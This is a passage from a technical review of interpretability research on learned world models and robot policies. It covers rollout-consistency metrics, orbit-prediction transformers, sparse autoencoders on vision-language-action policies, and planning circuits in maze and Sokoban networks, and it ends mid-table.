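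Now suppose the learned function ignores gravity and keeps the velocity constant. It predicts $(1.6, -0.4)$. A linear probe on the encoder's output still recovers the current angle and velocity perfectly, and the predicted angle of 0.6 is also correct. The first error in the angle appears one step later, when the model predicts 0.70 but the pendulum is at 0.65.

A collapsed model maps every state to $(0, 0)$ and always predicts $(0, 0)$. It meets the first condition exactly, but its latent state is useless to a controller. Injectivity rules out this model, and also a less obvious failure in which the latent state holds only the pendulum's energy. Without friction or a motor, the energy never changes within an episode, so predicting "no change" is exactly right. This latent state varies between episodes because the energy does, but it doesn't show which way the pendulum is swinging.

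### Scoring a rollout

Trained networks meet the first condition only approximately, and latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how closely. The model starts at the beginning of each test episode $e$, receives the recorded actions and predicts $H$ steps without new observations. Let $\hat z_e^{(j)}$ be coordinate $j$ of the predicted latent state at step $H$, and $z_e^{(j)}$ the same coordinate inferred from the real observations. Then

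$$R_j^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \big(z_e^{(j)} - \hat z_e^{(j)}\big)^2}{V_j}, \qquad V_j = \sum_e \big(z_e^{(j)} - \bar z^{(j)}\big)^2, \qquad \mathrm{LRC}(H) = \frac{\sum_j V_j R_j^2}{\sum_j V_j},$$

where $\bar z^{(j)}$ is the mean over episodes. A perfect rollout scores 100%, and one that does no better than the mean latent state scores 0%. For a completely collapsed model the formula divides zero by zero, but the energy-only model would score 100%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train nonlinear probes to check how much of the physical state the latent state contains.

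The weights $V_j$ can hide a serious error. Suppose a latent state has one coordinate for the angle and one for the velocity, with equal variance, and the rollout predicts the angle perfectly but the velocity no better than its mean would. The LRC is 50%. If the encoder scales the velocity down by a factor of ten, that coordinate has a hundredth of the variance and the LRC rises to 99%, although the latent state holds the same information and the rollout still fails to predict the velocity. LRC is therefore only a rough way to compare models with different latent spaces.

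A low score does not always mean the dynamics are wrong either. When the pendulum above is nearly upright, an error of 0.01 radians in the starting angle grows to about 0.08 radians within a second, even if every later step is exact. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider saw this kind of growth when they gave a cart-pole planner the simulator's exact transitions but a slightly wrong reading of the state. LRC collapsed, but the reward could stay high, presumably because the planner restarted from each new reading. When they added noise to the transitions instead, probes still recovered the state perfectly, but both LRC and the reward fell.

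### Three models on three simple systems

The main experiment covers DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM on the pendulum, the cart and pole, and Reacher. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained separate versions of each model on images and on the simulator's state, with four runs per combination. LeWM's published code accepts only images, so they wrote a version that takes the state.

The probes recovered positions well, with errors between 0% and 7% of the shuffled-label control's in most conditions. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% across the three systems and were clearly higher for models trained on images than for models trained on states. Prediction errors for velocity were largest when the system was moving fast, which is also when a small mistake affects the next position most.

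DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards from images even though their rollouts went wrong within a few steps. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that training on reward allows shortcuts that work for one task, or that the policy and value networks hold predictive information that the transition function lacks. Letcher and colleagues extracted transition models from Q-values, which fits the second suggestion. A simpler reason is that neither controller needs a long accurate rollout while it acts. DreamerV3's policy responds to a latent state that includes the latest image, and TD-MPC2 replans after every action. LeWM has no controller trained on reward, so its planner depends entirely on the model's predictions.

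LRC and reward are only loosely connected in the cart and pole results. The reward can reach 1,000, and the velocity error is again measured relative to the shuffled control.

| Model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward | Velocity error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 | 2.3% |
| TD-MPC2, state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 | 1.2% |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 | 1.8% |
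| LeWM, state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 | 0.7% |
| LeWM, three images plus true velocity | 99.6% | 96.3% | 178 | 1.3% |
| LeWM, one image plus true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 | 1.3% |

The paper's abstract goes too far in claiming that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. When LeWM receives the state (positions and velocities) as input, its rollouts are almost perfect after 30 steps, a probe can read the velocities, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider themselves count the task as solved. This version only has to learn how the state changes, so the claim is better supported for models that learn from images.

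LeWM with three ordinary images shows the opposite pattern to TD-MPC2, with a high LRC after 10 steps (96.7%) but a low reward (151). The high LRC is weaker evidence that the model follows the physics than it seems. When LeWM received a single image, its velocity error rose to 130%, worse than the control, but its LRC after 10 steps was still 79.4%. The test episodes start at widely varied angles with almost no velocity, so the cart and pole probably don't move far in 10 steps, and a model can score well by predicting little change.

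### Supplying the velocity

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider added the true velocities to some image models. If missing velocities cause the bad rollouts, these models should do better. During a rollout, they received the velocities only at the start and had to predict later velocities themselves.

The change raised TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8% with three images. In the version with a single image, LRC fell to 5% by step 30, but the model still earned a reward of 865.

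LeWM improved to an LRC of 96.3% after 30 steps, yet its reward rose only from 151 to 178. The researchers attribute this to the pole taking longer than 30 steps to swing up. The remaining error may also matter. By the formula $\sqrt{1 - R^2}$, an LRC of 96.3% leaves a typical error of 19% of a standard deviation, compared with 3% for the state-trained model's 99.9%. A planner that compares hundreds of similar action sequences could well be sensitive to this sixfold difference.

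Adding velocities to DreamerV3 lowered its LRC after 10 steps from 63.8% to 37.9%, although the paper's text describes them as having no effect. The velocity error hardly improved, falling from 9.5% to 8.1%. The researchers suspect a mismatch, because the added velocities help determine DreamerV3's random part while observations arrive but not during a rollout.

### Scrambling the state

Unlike states, images are also a complicated function of the physical variables. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's experiment with a scrambled cart-pole state isolates this difference, because the scrambling layers are invertible and so lose no information.

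LeWM solved the task with no scrambling and with one layer, but failed with two or three. Each layer multiplies the five numbers by a matrix, and a nonlinear function acts only between layers. One layer is therefore a linear change of coordinates, and LeWM failed as soon as the scrambling became nonlinear. Its position error was about 0.5% with one layer and over 1.5% with two. The ordinary image model also failed, with an error slightly above 1%. Both models thus lost control completely even though the errors in reading the present state were very small. All the models received the same randomly drawn scrambling at each depth, so another draw might change the number of layers at which LeWM fails.

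### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A model can also make accurate predictions without having learned the underlying physics. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explains falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits learns Newton's law of gravitation.

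The training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions taken every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins spanning 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 on systems not in its training data.

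Vafa and colleagues then applied an inductive bias probe, in which they train the network a little further on a new task with few examples and observe how it fills in the rest. Despite its name, the probe does not read activations. In Othello, for example, the researchers assign every board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on some labelled games, and have it label others. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network organises games by their boards, games that lead to the same board should always get the same label, and games that lead to different boards should often get different ones. Both checks are necessary because a network that always answers 0 would pass the first.

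An orbit's state is continuous, so the researchers instead created 100 tasks whose answers were weighted sums of the masses, positions and velocities. They compared the network with an oracle, a simple model that received those quantities directly. The network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

The force itself was the most direct test. Newton's law gives its size as

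$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and ran a symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the network's predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, one of which was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The same search on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law each time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

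However, the force test depends on a planet's mass, and the orbits contain very little information about it. A light planet's acceleration doesn't depend on its own mass, and the simulation left out the planets' pull on each other. But the oracle received the mass as an input. Acceleration would be a fairer target than force. The five formulas also don't necessarily represent five laws, because searching for a formula that fits poor predictions can return very different expressions after a small change in the data.

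The Othello results are harder to explain away, since the moves determine the board completely. The transformer trained on games was no better than an untrained copy at giving equal boards equal labels (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect), and it was worse at telling different boards apart. Networks trained to output the board often produced a wrong one that still allowed exactly the right next moves. These results are compatible with those of Nanda and colleagues, who edited the board inside a trained network and changed its moves accordingly, because a network can rely on the board for the task it was trained on but use something else when it learns a new task from a few examples.

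### How the data format and the context decide between Kepler and Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to choices in the network's design. One is the use of bins to represent coordinates. Each bin starts with a random vector, so before training, bin 3,500 is no closer to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe on these vectors recovers the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, which leaves a typical error of 37% of a standard deviation. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit looks like four blurred clouds. Without an accurate distance to the sun, the network can't compute a force that depends on it.

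In small experiments on sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the map follows

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33},$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Fewer bins help, but they also make the predictions coarser.

Entering the coordinates as plain numbers avoids the problem, because nearby positions then have similar values from the start. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute that result to small errors that build up when the network uses its own predictions as input, with no bins to round them off. They added noise to the past positions during training to teach the network to handle such errors, and plain numbers then worked better than bins at every amount of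 data they tried.

Even so, a network with a long context learned Kepler's solution, fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continuing it. Representations of the force appeared when the researchers restricted the network to the most recent positions. The equation of motion suggests why. For a small time step $\Delta t$ and a sun of mass $M$, the planet's position vector $\vec r$ obeys approximately

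$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - GM\,\Delta t^2\,\frac{\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions has too few points to fit an ellipse, so it must compute the last term to predict accurately.

This also makes finding a force less surprising. Rearranging the equation gives the force term as a weighted sum of three successive positions, so a linear probe can read it from any layer that contains both the network's inputs and its prediction. Evidence that the network calculates the force before making its prediction would require an intervention, such as changing the encoded force and checking whether the predicted orbit bends by the right amount.

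The original data may also have favoured Kepler's method. In one week the Sun's pull moves the Earth about 0.0145 astronomical units away from a straight path, and one bin is 0.0143 units wide. For Jupiter the deviation is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. A network can therefore learn almost nothing about the force on an outer planet from three weekly positions, and the six-month intervals are far too long for the approximation above. A network trained on such data should predict better if it uses a long history. Liu and colleagues used an easier case, a single planet around a fixed sun whose strength never varies. Their result shows that a transformer can learn a local force law, but not yet that it would do so across many different solar systems.

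### Collisions and hidden objects

Contact and occlusion are harder cases for a robot than the smooth motion of planets and pendulums. During contact, velocities change almost instantly, and during occlusion, the model has to keep track of an object it can't see. In *Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether a model's internal emphasis shifts when such an event occurs.

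The researchers generated 900 sequences, 300 each of free motion, collisions and occlusions. Three small networks with different architectures took eight frames of object states, rather than images, as input and predicted the next eight. The networks received no actions, event labels or true positions of hidden objects.

In all three networks, a probe could identify the type of event from the hidden state. Readouts related to contact became stronger in collisions, and readouts related to hidden objects became stronger in occlusions, while free motion mostly involved position and velocity. The next step was to remove the direction that a readout uses and measure the effect on the prediction error $L$ during the event:

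$$\text{effect} = L_{\text{direction removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}.$$

Liu and Chen compared this with removing random directions, random subspaces and the directions for the wrong category. The result was clearest for the contact directions around the moment of collision. Removing the directions for hidden objects also made predictions worse during long occlusions, but the comparison with the controls was mixed, so those directions may not be specific to hidden objects.

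The contact result shows that the predictions depend on a particular direction, but not that the predicted collisions are physically right. A researcher could check this directly by comparing the objects' total momentum before and after each predicted collision, which should be equal in a closed system. The comparison wouldn't require a probe, because these networks predict positions and velocities as numbers.

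### Reading the physics out or building it in

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) want AI systems that discover scientific laws. In *From Observation to Insight*, they argue from failures like the one on orbits that interpretability explains the model, not the world. If a network predicts orbits with rules of thumb, even a perfect account of its activations will yield only those rules. They therefore propose making networks learn reusable mechanisms during training.

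The argument is sound for scientific discovery but weaker for robotics, where engineers often need to understand the model itself. If a robot drops a glass because its world model underestimates how fast things fall, it is useful for an engineer to find that mistaken rule. Posner and colleagues also rely heavily on the orbit study, but later work by Liu and colleagues suggests that modest changes to the input and context are enough to produce a force law in that setting, without a new kind of architecture.

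A year earlier, Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, had already proposed ways to build physical structure in. Their definition asks for a map $v$ from latent states to physical ones such that

$$v(\hat f(z)) = f(v(z)).$$

This resembles the first condition for a faithful model, but in the opposite direction. It lets the latent state contain other things, such as the lighting, as long as the physical part evolves correctly.

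The four principles are to reserve parts of the latent state for particular purposes, to make it respond predictably to known changes in the image, to train on any available physical labels, even rough ones, and to generate the parts of an image with separate decoders. Peper and colleagues tried each principle on a cart and pole and on a simulated lunar lander. Their latent state had 64 numbers, and they trained the first few to match physical variables. The first three principles generally reduced the error in predicting the physical state, although the second did little for the cart and pole.

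Replacing the single decoder with separate ones made the reconstructed images worse, even though the separate decoders received the exact physical state and the single decoder did not. The error rose from 0.029 to 0.052 for the cart and pole and from 0.19 to 0.31 for the lander. The advantage of the separate decoders is that they are smaller, by 78% for the lander, which makes them easier to verify mathematically. Labelling a number doesn't establish that it controls the prediction, because the unlabelled numbers may hold a second copy of the pole's angle that the transition function uses. A researcher would still have to intervene on the labelled number to find out.

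Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, use no physical labels. They train directly on the faithfulness condition, but over many steps instead of one. The transition function predicts a rate of change, and the model adds it up:

$$\hat z_{j+1} = \hat z_j + \Delta t\,\hat f(\hat z_j, a_j), \qquad \mathcal L = \sum_{j=1}^{K} w_j \lVert z_j - \hat z_j \rVert^2 + \lambda \mathcal R,$$

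where $z_j$ is the encoding of the real observations, $w_j$ weights each step and $\mathcal R$ penalises collapse. LeWM's training corresponds to $K = 1$, where a small error in velocity costs almost nothing. With $K$ between 10 and 40, the same error accumulates and the training corrects it.

Averaged over the three systems, world2vec reaches an LRC of 96% to 98% after one second from images, compared with 52% for DreamerV3, 16% for TD-MPC2 and 0% for LeWM. It has about 300,000 parameters, while the others have 5 to 18 million. Planning with the better of its two versions scores 826 on the pendulum and 895 on Reacher without any training on reward, but only 232 on the cart and pole. The metric and the model come from the same research group, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

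Because LRC can be high even when the latent state is uninformative, Schmidt and colleagues add a retrieval test, in which the predicted latent state must be closer to the true future than to any of 512 decoys. For the cart and pole model with LeWM's penalty against collapse, lengthening the training from 1 to 40 steps raised LRC from 0% to 89%, but the $R^2$ of a nonlinear probe for the physical state stayed at about 0.39. The model had learned to predict its latent state well, but that state lacked most of the physics, much like the pendulum model that stores only energy. The retrieval score was only 37%, so it was a better indicator of the problem than LRC.

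Longer training rollouts did help when the model received scrambled values for the cart's position and the pole's angle instead of images. Both versions solved the task even with five layers, while one-step versions of the same model failed. This suggests that LeWM's failure at two layers was due more to one-step training than to nonlinear inputs themselves, although the two experiments scrambled the state somewhat differently.

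A linear map with an offset can translate latent states from one training run of world2vec into those of another with an $R^2$ of over 0.95, compared with 0.43 for DreamerV3. A direction found in one run could therefore carry over to another. World2vec also predicts a rate of change, so a model trained on Reacher at 10 steps per second could run at 50 with a smaller $\Delta t$. In the one episode shown, the return was slightly higher at the faster rate.

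Schmidt and colleagues also replaced the network $\hat f$ with a weighted sum of polynomial terms, using a penalty that favours few terms, so the learned dynamics can be written out as an equation. They tested this on 71 chaotic systems without actions or images, and the example they show is one of the ten with the best rollouts. The latent coordinates are still a mixture of the physical ones, so they had to use the true states to fit a mapping before they could write the equation in physical variables. If a system's state can't be measured, the equation would stay in the latent coordinates.

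## Features and circuits found without a list of variables

Every probe described so far began with a quantity that a researcher had chosen, but a robot policy may depend on something that nobody thought to label. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn features without a list of variables, although researchers still need labels afterward to work out what a feature means. In a few small networks, researchers have also traced circuits, the weights and activations through which a network computes one quantity from another.

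### Training a sparse autoencoder on a robot policy

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on OpenVLA and π0.5. They ran both policies for 50 episodes per task on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks, and saved the activations after selected layers. They kept each token's vector $h$ separate because averaging the vectors first can ruin the policy's actions.

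The encoder and decoder work as in the basic SAE, except that a selection step keeps only the highest of the encoder's scores and sets the rest to zero:

$$c = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \tilde h = W_d c + b_d .$$

For a batch of $B$ vectors, BatchTopK keeps the $kB$ highest scores, here with $k = 64$. A vector therefore has 64 active features on average, but a complicated one can have more. With $k = 2$ and two vectors, for example, BatchTopK keeps four scores, and three of them might belong to one vector. BatchTopK replaces the basic SAE's penalty $\lambda \lVert c \rVert_1$, so the researcher sets the average number of active features directly.

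Training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \lVert h_i - \tilde h_i \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{aux}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} .$$

The auxiliary term helps train dead features, which never reach the top scores. These features have no influence on the reconstruction, so the first term can't improve them. For OpenVLA, the dictionary has 32,768 features for a layer of 4,096 numbers. For π0.5, it has only as many features as the layer has numbers, 2,048 in the vision-language backbone and 1,024 in the action expert.

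It is easier to see what an experiment on such features can establish in a maze, where the right answer is known.

### The map inside a maze solver

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) studies two transformers, Stan and Terry, trained to solve mazes of up to 7 × 7 squares. Each network receives a maze as a shuffled text list of connections between neighbouring squares, with a semicolon after each connection, followed by the start and the target. It then has to write out the path. Both networks have six layers and about 19 million parameters. Stan solves 96.6% of mazes and Terry solves 94.3%. They differ mainly in how they encode a token's position. Stan learns a separate vector for each position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which depends on the distance between tokens.

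In the first layer, some attention heads attend from each semicolon to the token one or three positions back, where the two connected squares are named. The vector at the semicolon therefore contains information about both squares. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's do this. In Stan, those three heads divide the maze like a chessboard, with one handling mostly the "white" squares and the other two mostly the "black" ones.

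Spies and colleagues trained an SAE on the activations after this layer. Replacing the activations with the SAE's copy did not change the networks' behaviour. To find the features for each connection, the researchers trained decision trees, which classify by a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict from the features whether the text had just listed that connection. Terry has one feature per connection. Stan has two, one specific to the connection and a generic one shared by all connections. The researchers suggest that this is why earlier attempts to edit such networks along a single probe direction failed.

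They also checked that the heads and the features belong to the same circuit by replacing a head's output at a semicolon with its average over 500 examples that lacked the connection. The SAE features for that connection responded, and the same chessboard pattern appeared.

Finally, they edited the map by turning a connection's feature up to its maximum or down to zero at every semicolon, in 200 mazes per connection, and checked whether the path fit the edited maze. Adding a connection worked more often than removing one. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. But adding a connection writes it at dozens of semicolons, whereas removing one changes only the semicolon where the feature was active, and later layers can still use the two squares' names in the text.

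Stan cannot solve mazes with longer lists of connections than those in its training data. Yet when the researchers added a maze connection inside the network, Stan used it in 35% of cases. This suggests that Stan's difficulty lies partly in reading a long list, not only in using a larger map. The circuit explains how the networks build the map, but not how they find a path through it.

### How a Sokoban network represents a plan

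In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid but cannot pull a box back, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. A recurrent network called DRC plays the game well, although its designers trained it on reward alone and gave it no transition function. Its hidden state has the same shape as the board, with 32 numbers per square in each of three layers. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. Before each move, the network runs through its layers three times, updating each square's numbers using that square's numbers and those of its eight neighbours.

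Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, first guessed what a plan would contain. For each square, one linear probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, if at all. Another predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it. The probes used only the 32 numbers at that square and did far better than probes on the raw board. Adding the neighbouring squares hardly helped, so the network seems to keep the plan for a square at the square itself. When the player was made to wait for five steps, the probes predicted its later moves better with each extra pass through the layers, so the network was improving its plan during the wait.

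They then tried to change the plan. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's "never" direction along the short route and pointed the first square towards the long route. The player took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random directions of similar length. The same edit to a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random directions. The random results had a standard deviation of up to 38 percentage points across five draws, so a few random directions must have worked quite often.

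Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, 2025) found that the probes are unnecessary. They inspected all 96 channels of a DRC network trained on 10 × 10 boards and found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, directly represent future movements. If a "right" channel for boxes is active at a square, a box on that square will move right.

Suppose a box stands at row 2, column 2, and its target is at row 4, column 4. One solution is to push the box down twice and then right twice. The plan for the box is then four activations, with the "down" channel active at (2, 2) and (3, 2) and the "right" channel active at (4, 2) and (4, 3).

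### How the network extends the plan

The network builds such a path from both ends. Its encoder detects boxes and targets and activates a few path squares beside them. The recurrent weights then extend these short segments by one square at a time. Leaving out the network's gates, the update for the "down" channel $D$ at row $r$ and column $q$ looks roughly like this:

$$D'(r,q) = D(r,q) + a\,D(r-1,q) + b\,D(r+1,q) + \text{turns} - \text{obstacles}.$$

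The term with $a$ works forwards from the box. If the box will move down from (2, 2), it will arrive at (3, 2), so activity at (2, 2) raises the activity at (3, 2) that represents moving the box down again. The term with $b$ works backwards from the target. A box that moves down from (3, 2) could have arrived from (2, 2), so activity at (3, 2) raises activity at (2, 2).

Other weights connect the channels for different directions and let the path turn. They are smaller than the weights for going straight, so the network tends to turn only when it can't go straight. The encoder and the channels that mark fixed objects add negative values at walls, targets and squares next to boxes, which stop the path from extending further.

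These negative values also let the network abandon a bad plan. If a path runs into a wall, the weights that extended the path also carry the negative value back along it, erasing its last few steps so that another path can take over. Where two paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

Sometimes two boxes must cross the same square in different directions at different times. The network stores the later move in a long-term channel and transfers it to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

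The weights $a$ and $b$ contain part of a transition function, the rule that a push moves a box by one square. Researchers can therefore identify where this network stores such knowledge, which the proof by Richens and colleagues could not show for an agent.

Several experiments support this account. Taufeeque and colleagues erased the path channels' values from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels from the current image. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Editing the box channels changed the player's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for probe directions.

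Taufeeque and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing the weights instead of the activations. If the extension weights carry a path forwards, strengthening them should help the network hold longer paths. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. This is only one level, but they would have had little reason to try that change without knowing the mechanism.

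The account is incomplete because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels. They labelled the others by hand, though they found the same structure in four more networks. A demanding test would be to build a network using only the parts described and count how many levels it solves.

### Why a robot arm is harder

Sokoban suits this kind of analysis unusually well because the hidden state has a cell for each square of the board, every push moves a box exactly one square, and the same small set of weights applies everywhere on the board. A robot arm moves through continuous space, and an object may slide, tip over or slip out of the gripper, so shifting a pattern by one cell cannot describe these outcomes.

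DreamerV3's memory has no spatial layout, because the architecture doesn't assign any of its numbers to a place. A researcher would have to discover how the network arranges its information before looking for weights that move it around. VLAs keep a grid of image patches, but each patch corresponds to a different part of the room whenever the camera moves.

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game. They consider it an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. In robot policies, researchers have found individual features and measured their effects, which is a much more modest result than finding an algorithm.

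### What reconstruction error does to a moving robot

An SAE never copies activations perfectly, and a robot's errors change the situations in which it acts next. Jin and colleagues therefore ran each policy with the activations at one layer replaced by the SAE's copy. The table gives averages over four groups of LIBERO tasks. A feature counts as used if it was active at least once.

| Policy and layer | Variance explained | Features used | Success, original | Success, SAE copy |
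|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, 0 | 91.1% | 94.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 16 | 99.9% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, 24 | 99.8% | 3.4% | 68.0% | 0.2% |
| OpenVLA, 31 | 99.5% | 8.0% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 backbone, 11 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, 11 | 98.4% | 84.9% | 96.4% | 95.8% |

OpenVLA fails every task when its layer 16 activations are replaced with reconstructions from an SAE that explains 99.9% of their variance. Jin and colleagues attribute this to OpenVLA's binned outputs, because a small error can change which bin it chooses. In failed runs, the policy typically began to command almost no movement, so the next camera image was the same as the last and the policy remained stuck. Small errors did little harm in π0.5, which outputs continuous movements.

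The variance figure for Jin's SAEs may also be misleading. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, trained an SAE on layer 20 of OpenVLA but left out two tokens whose vectors are far longer than the others. With about 50 active features per vector, their SAE left 19.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.1% to 0.2% for Jin's SAEs at layers 16 and 24. The two teams trained their SAEs differently, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if a few very long vectors account for most of the variance, an SAE can explain 99.9% of it by reconstructing those vectors and still lose the detail that determines the robot's movement.

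To test a single feature, a researcher can keep the reconstruction error out of the experiment. Jin and colleagues add only the difference that the edit makes to the reconstruction:

$$h' = h + W_d(c' - c),$$

where $c'$ is the code after the edit. Everything the SAE failed to copy stays in $h$. This protects the policy, but it leaves the missing part unexamined, and that part is informative. On one group of LIBERO tasks, a classifier could tell OpenVLA's successful episodes from its failures with 98% accuracy from the original activations, but only 79% from the SAE's features.

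### Matching features to events

In a language model, a researcher can read the passages on which a feature is active. A robot policy produces movements, so Jin and colleagues looked for events where the movement changes, without using the features to choose them. They took the recorded path of the robot's hand and found the smallest set of points that approximates it with straight lines. An episode usually has four to seven such points, often at a grasp or a release. They grouped similar points within each task by camera image, robot state and elapsed time, and kept the groups that appeared in at least half of the episodes.

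Next, they compared each feature's activation around an event with three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. For a template $\tilde q$ and an event at time $t$, the score is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\delta=-5}^{5} \tilde q(\delta)\,\bar c_{t+\delta}\Big),$$

where $\bar c$ is the feature's average activation at each time step. Each template has a mean of zero, so a feature that is always active scores zero, however strong it is. A feature that jumps from 0 to 1 at the event scores about 1.65 on the step-up template.

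The researchers then set the top features to zero, one at a time, throughout new episodes. In OpenVLA's last layer, removing one of the five best event features reduced success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Removing one of the features with the highest average activation reduced it only to about 64%, and removing a randomly chosen active feature had no effect. In π0.5's backbone, removing a single feature had little effect on success. In its action expert, removing a top feature reduced success from 96% to between 0% and 15%, whether the researchers had ranked features by events or by average activation. Ranking by events therefore helped to find influential features in OpenVLA but had no advantage over average activation in the action expert.

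These comparisons don't control for the size of the edit. Removing a strongly active feature changes the activations more than removing a weak one, so the policy may be reacting to the size of the change. Jin and colleagues checked this by reducing a feature to 60% of its strength and making equally large changes along other directions. In the last layer of the action expert, reducing the SAE feature lowered success from 99% to 77%, while the change along a random direction lowered it to 89%. The change along a direction from principal component analysis, a much simpler method that finds the main axes of variation, lowered it to 79.5%, almost as much as the SAE feature. In OpenVLA, none of these milder edits had a measurable effect.

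### Dead features, split features and clocks

An SAE has a large dictionary so that it can separate more concepts than the layer has dimensions. At layer 16 of OpenVLA, the SAE uses only 3.1% of its 32,768 features, or about 1,000, which is too few to do this for a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

Features can also split, so that one SAE uses several features where another uses one. When Jin and colleagues retrained their SAEs from different random starts, at most two of the top five event features matched between any two SAEs. Removing top features had a more stable effect on behaviour, reducing the action expert's success by 67 to 89 percentage points with each of three separately trained SAEs. Reporting the results of a ranking is therefore safer than treating one numbered feature as a part of the policy.

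Splitting can also hide a feature's importance, because removing one part leaves the others working. In the first layer of π0.5's backbone, removing a single feature lowered the success rate by at most about two percentage points on average, but removing 16 random features at once lowered it from 97.8% to 8% on one group of tasks. Removing 16 features also disturbs the model more than removing one, so splitting is only one possible explanation.

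A harder problem is that a feature may only track the phase of the task. In successful episodes, the hand usually approaches, grasps, carries and releases the object in that order. A feature that switches on at the grasp might represent the grasp, or just that the task is half finished. Jin and colleagues found that suppressing features chosen for an event in one task did about as much damage in another task. OpenVLA's success fell by 17.8 percentage points in the original task and 17.3 in the other. The researchers suggest that the features serve movements common to many tasks, but a general progress signal would give the same result. Holding the robot still before the grasp would help separate the two explanations, because time would pass without the task advancing.

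### Detecting failures from named features

A feature that only tracks the phase of a task may still help detect when a robot has stopped making progress. Ahmed and colleagues built a failure detector from SAE features in OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, which controls two arms. They used the older type of SAE, which has a sparsity penalty instead of top-k selection.

Naming the features still required a list of variables, because the researchers chose the concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They named a feature after a concept if the concept was true at least 90% of the time when the feature was active, and the feature was active in at least 5% of the cases where the concept was true. The name then had to pass the same test on new episodes. In OpenVLA, where the test included an unfamiliar task, SAE features passed but no single neuron or random direction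 did. A name describes when a feature is active, not what effect it has. When the researchers increased the activation of a π0.5 feature named for movement in one direction, the arm moved the opposite way.

For each named feature, the detector records whether it is active now, the fraction of the last 4, 16 and 64 frames in which it was active, and how often it has been switching on or off. A logistic regression combines these numbers into a score, and three high scores in a row trigger an alarm. The baseline is the same kind of detector that uses all the activations. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a random failed episode scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing would give 0.5. False alarms are the share of successful episodes with an alarm.

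| Policy and tasks | AUROC, all activations | AUROC, named features | False alarms, all activations | False alarms, named features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
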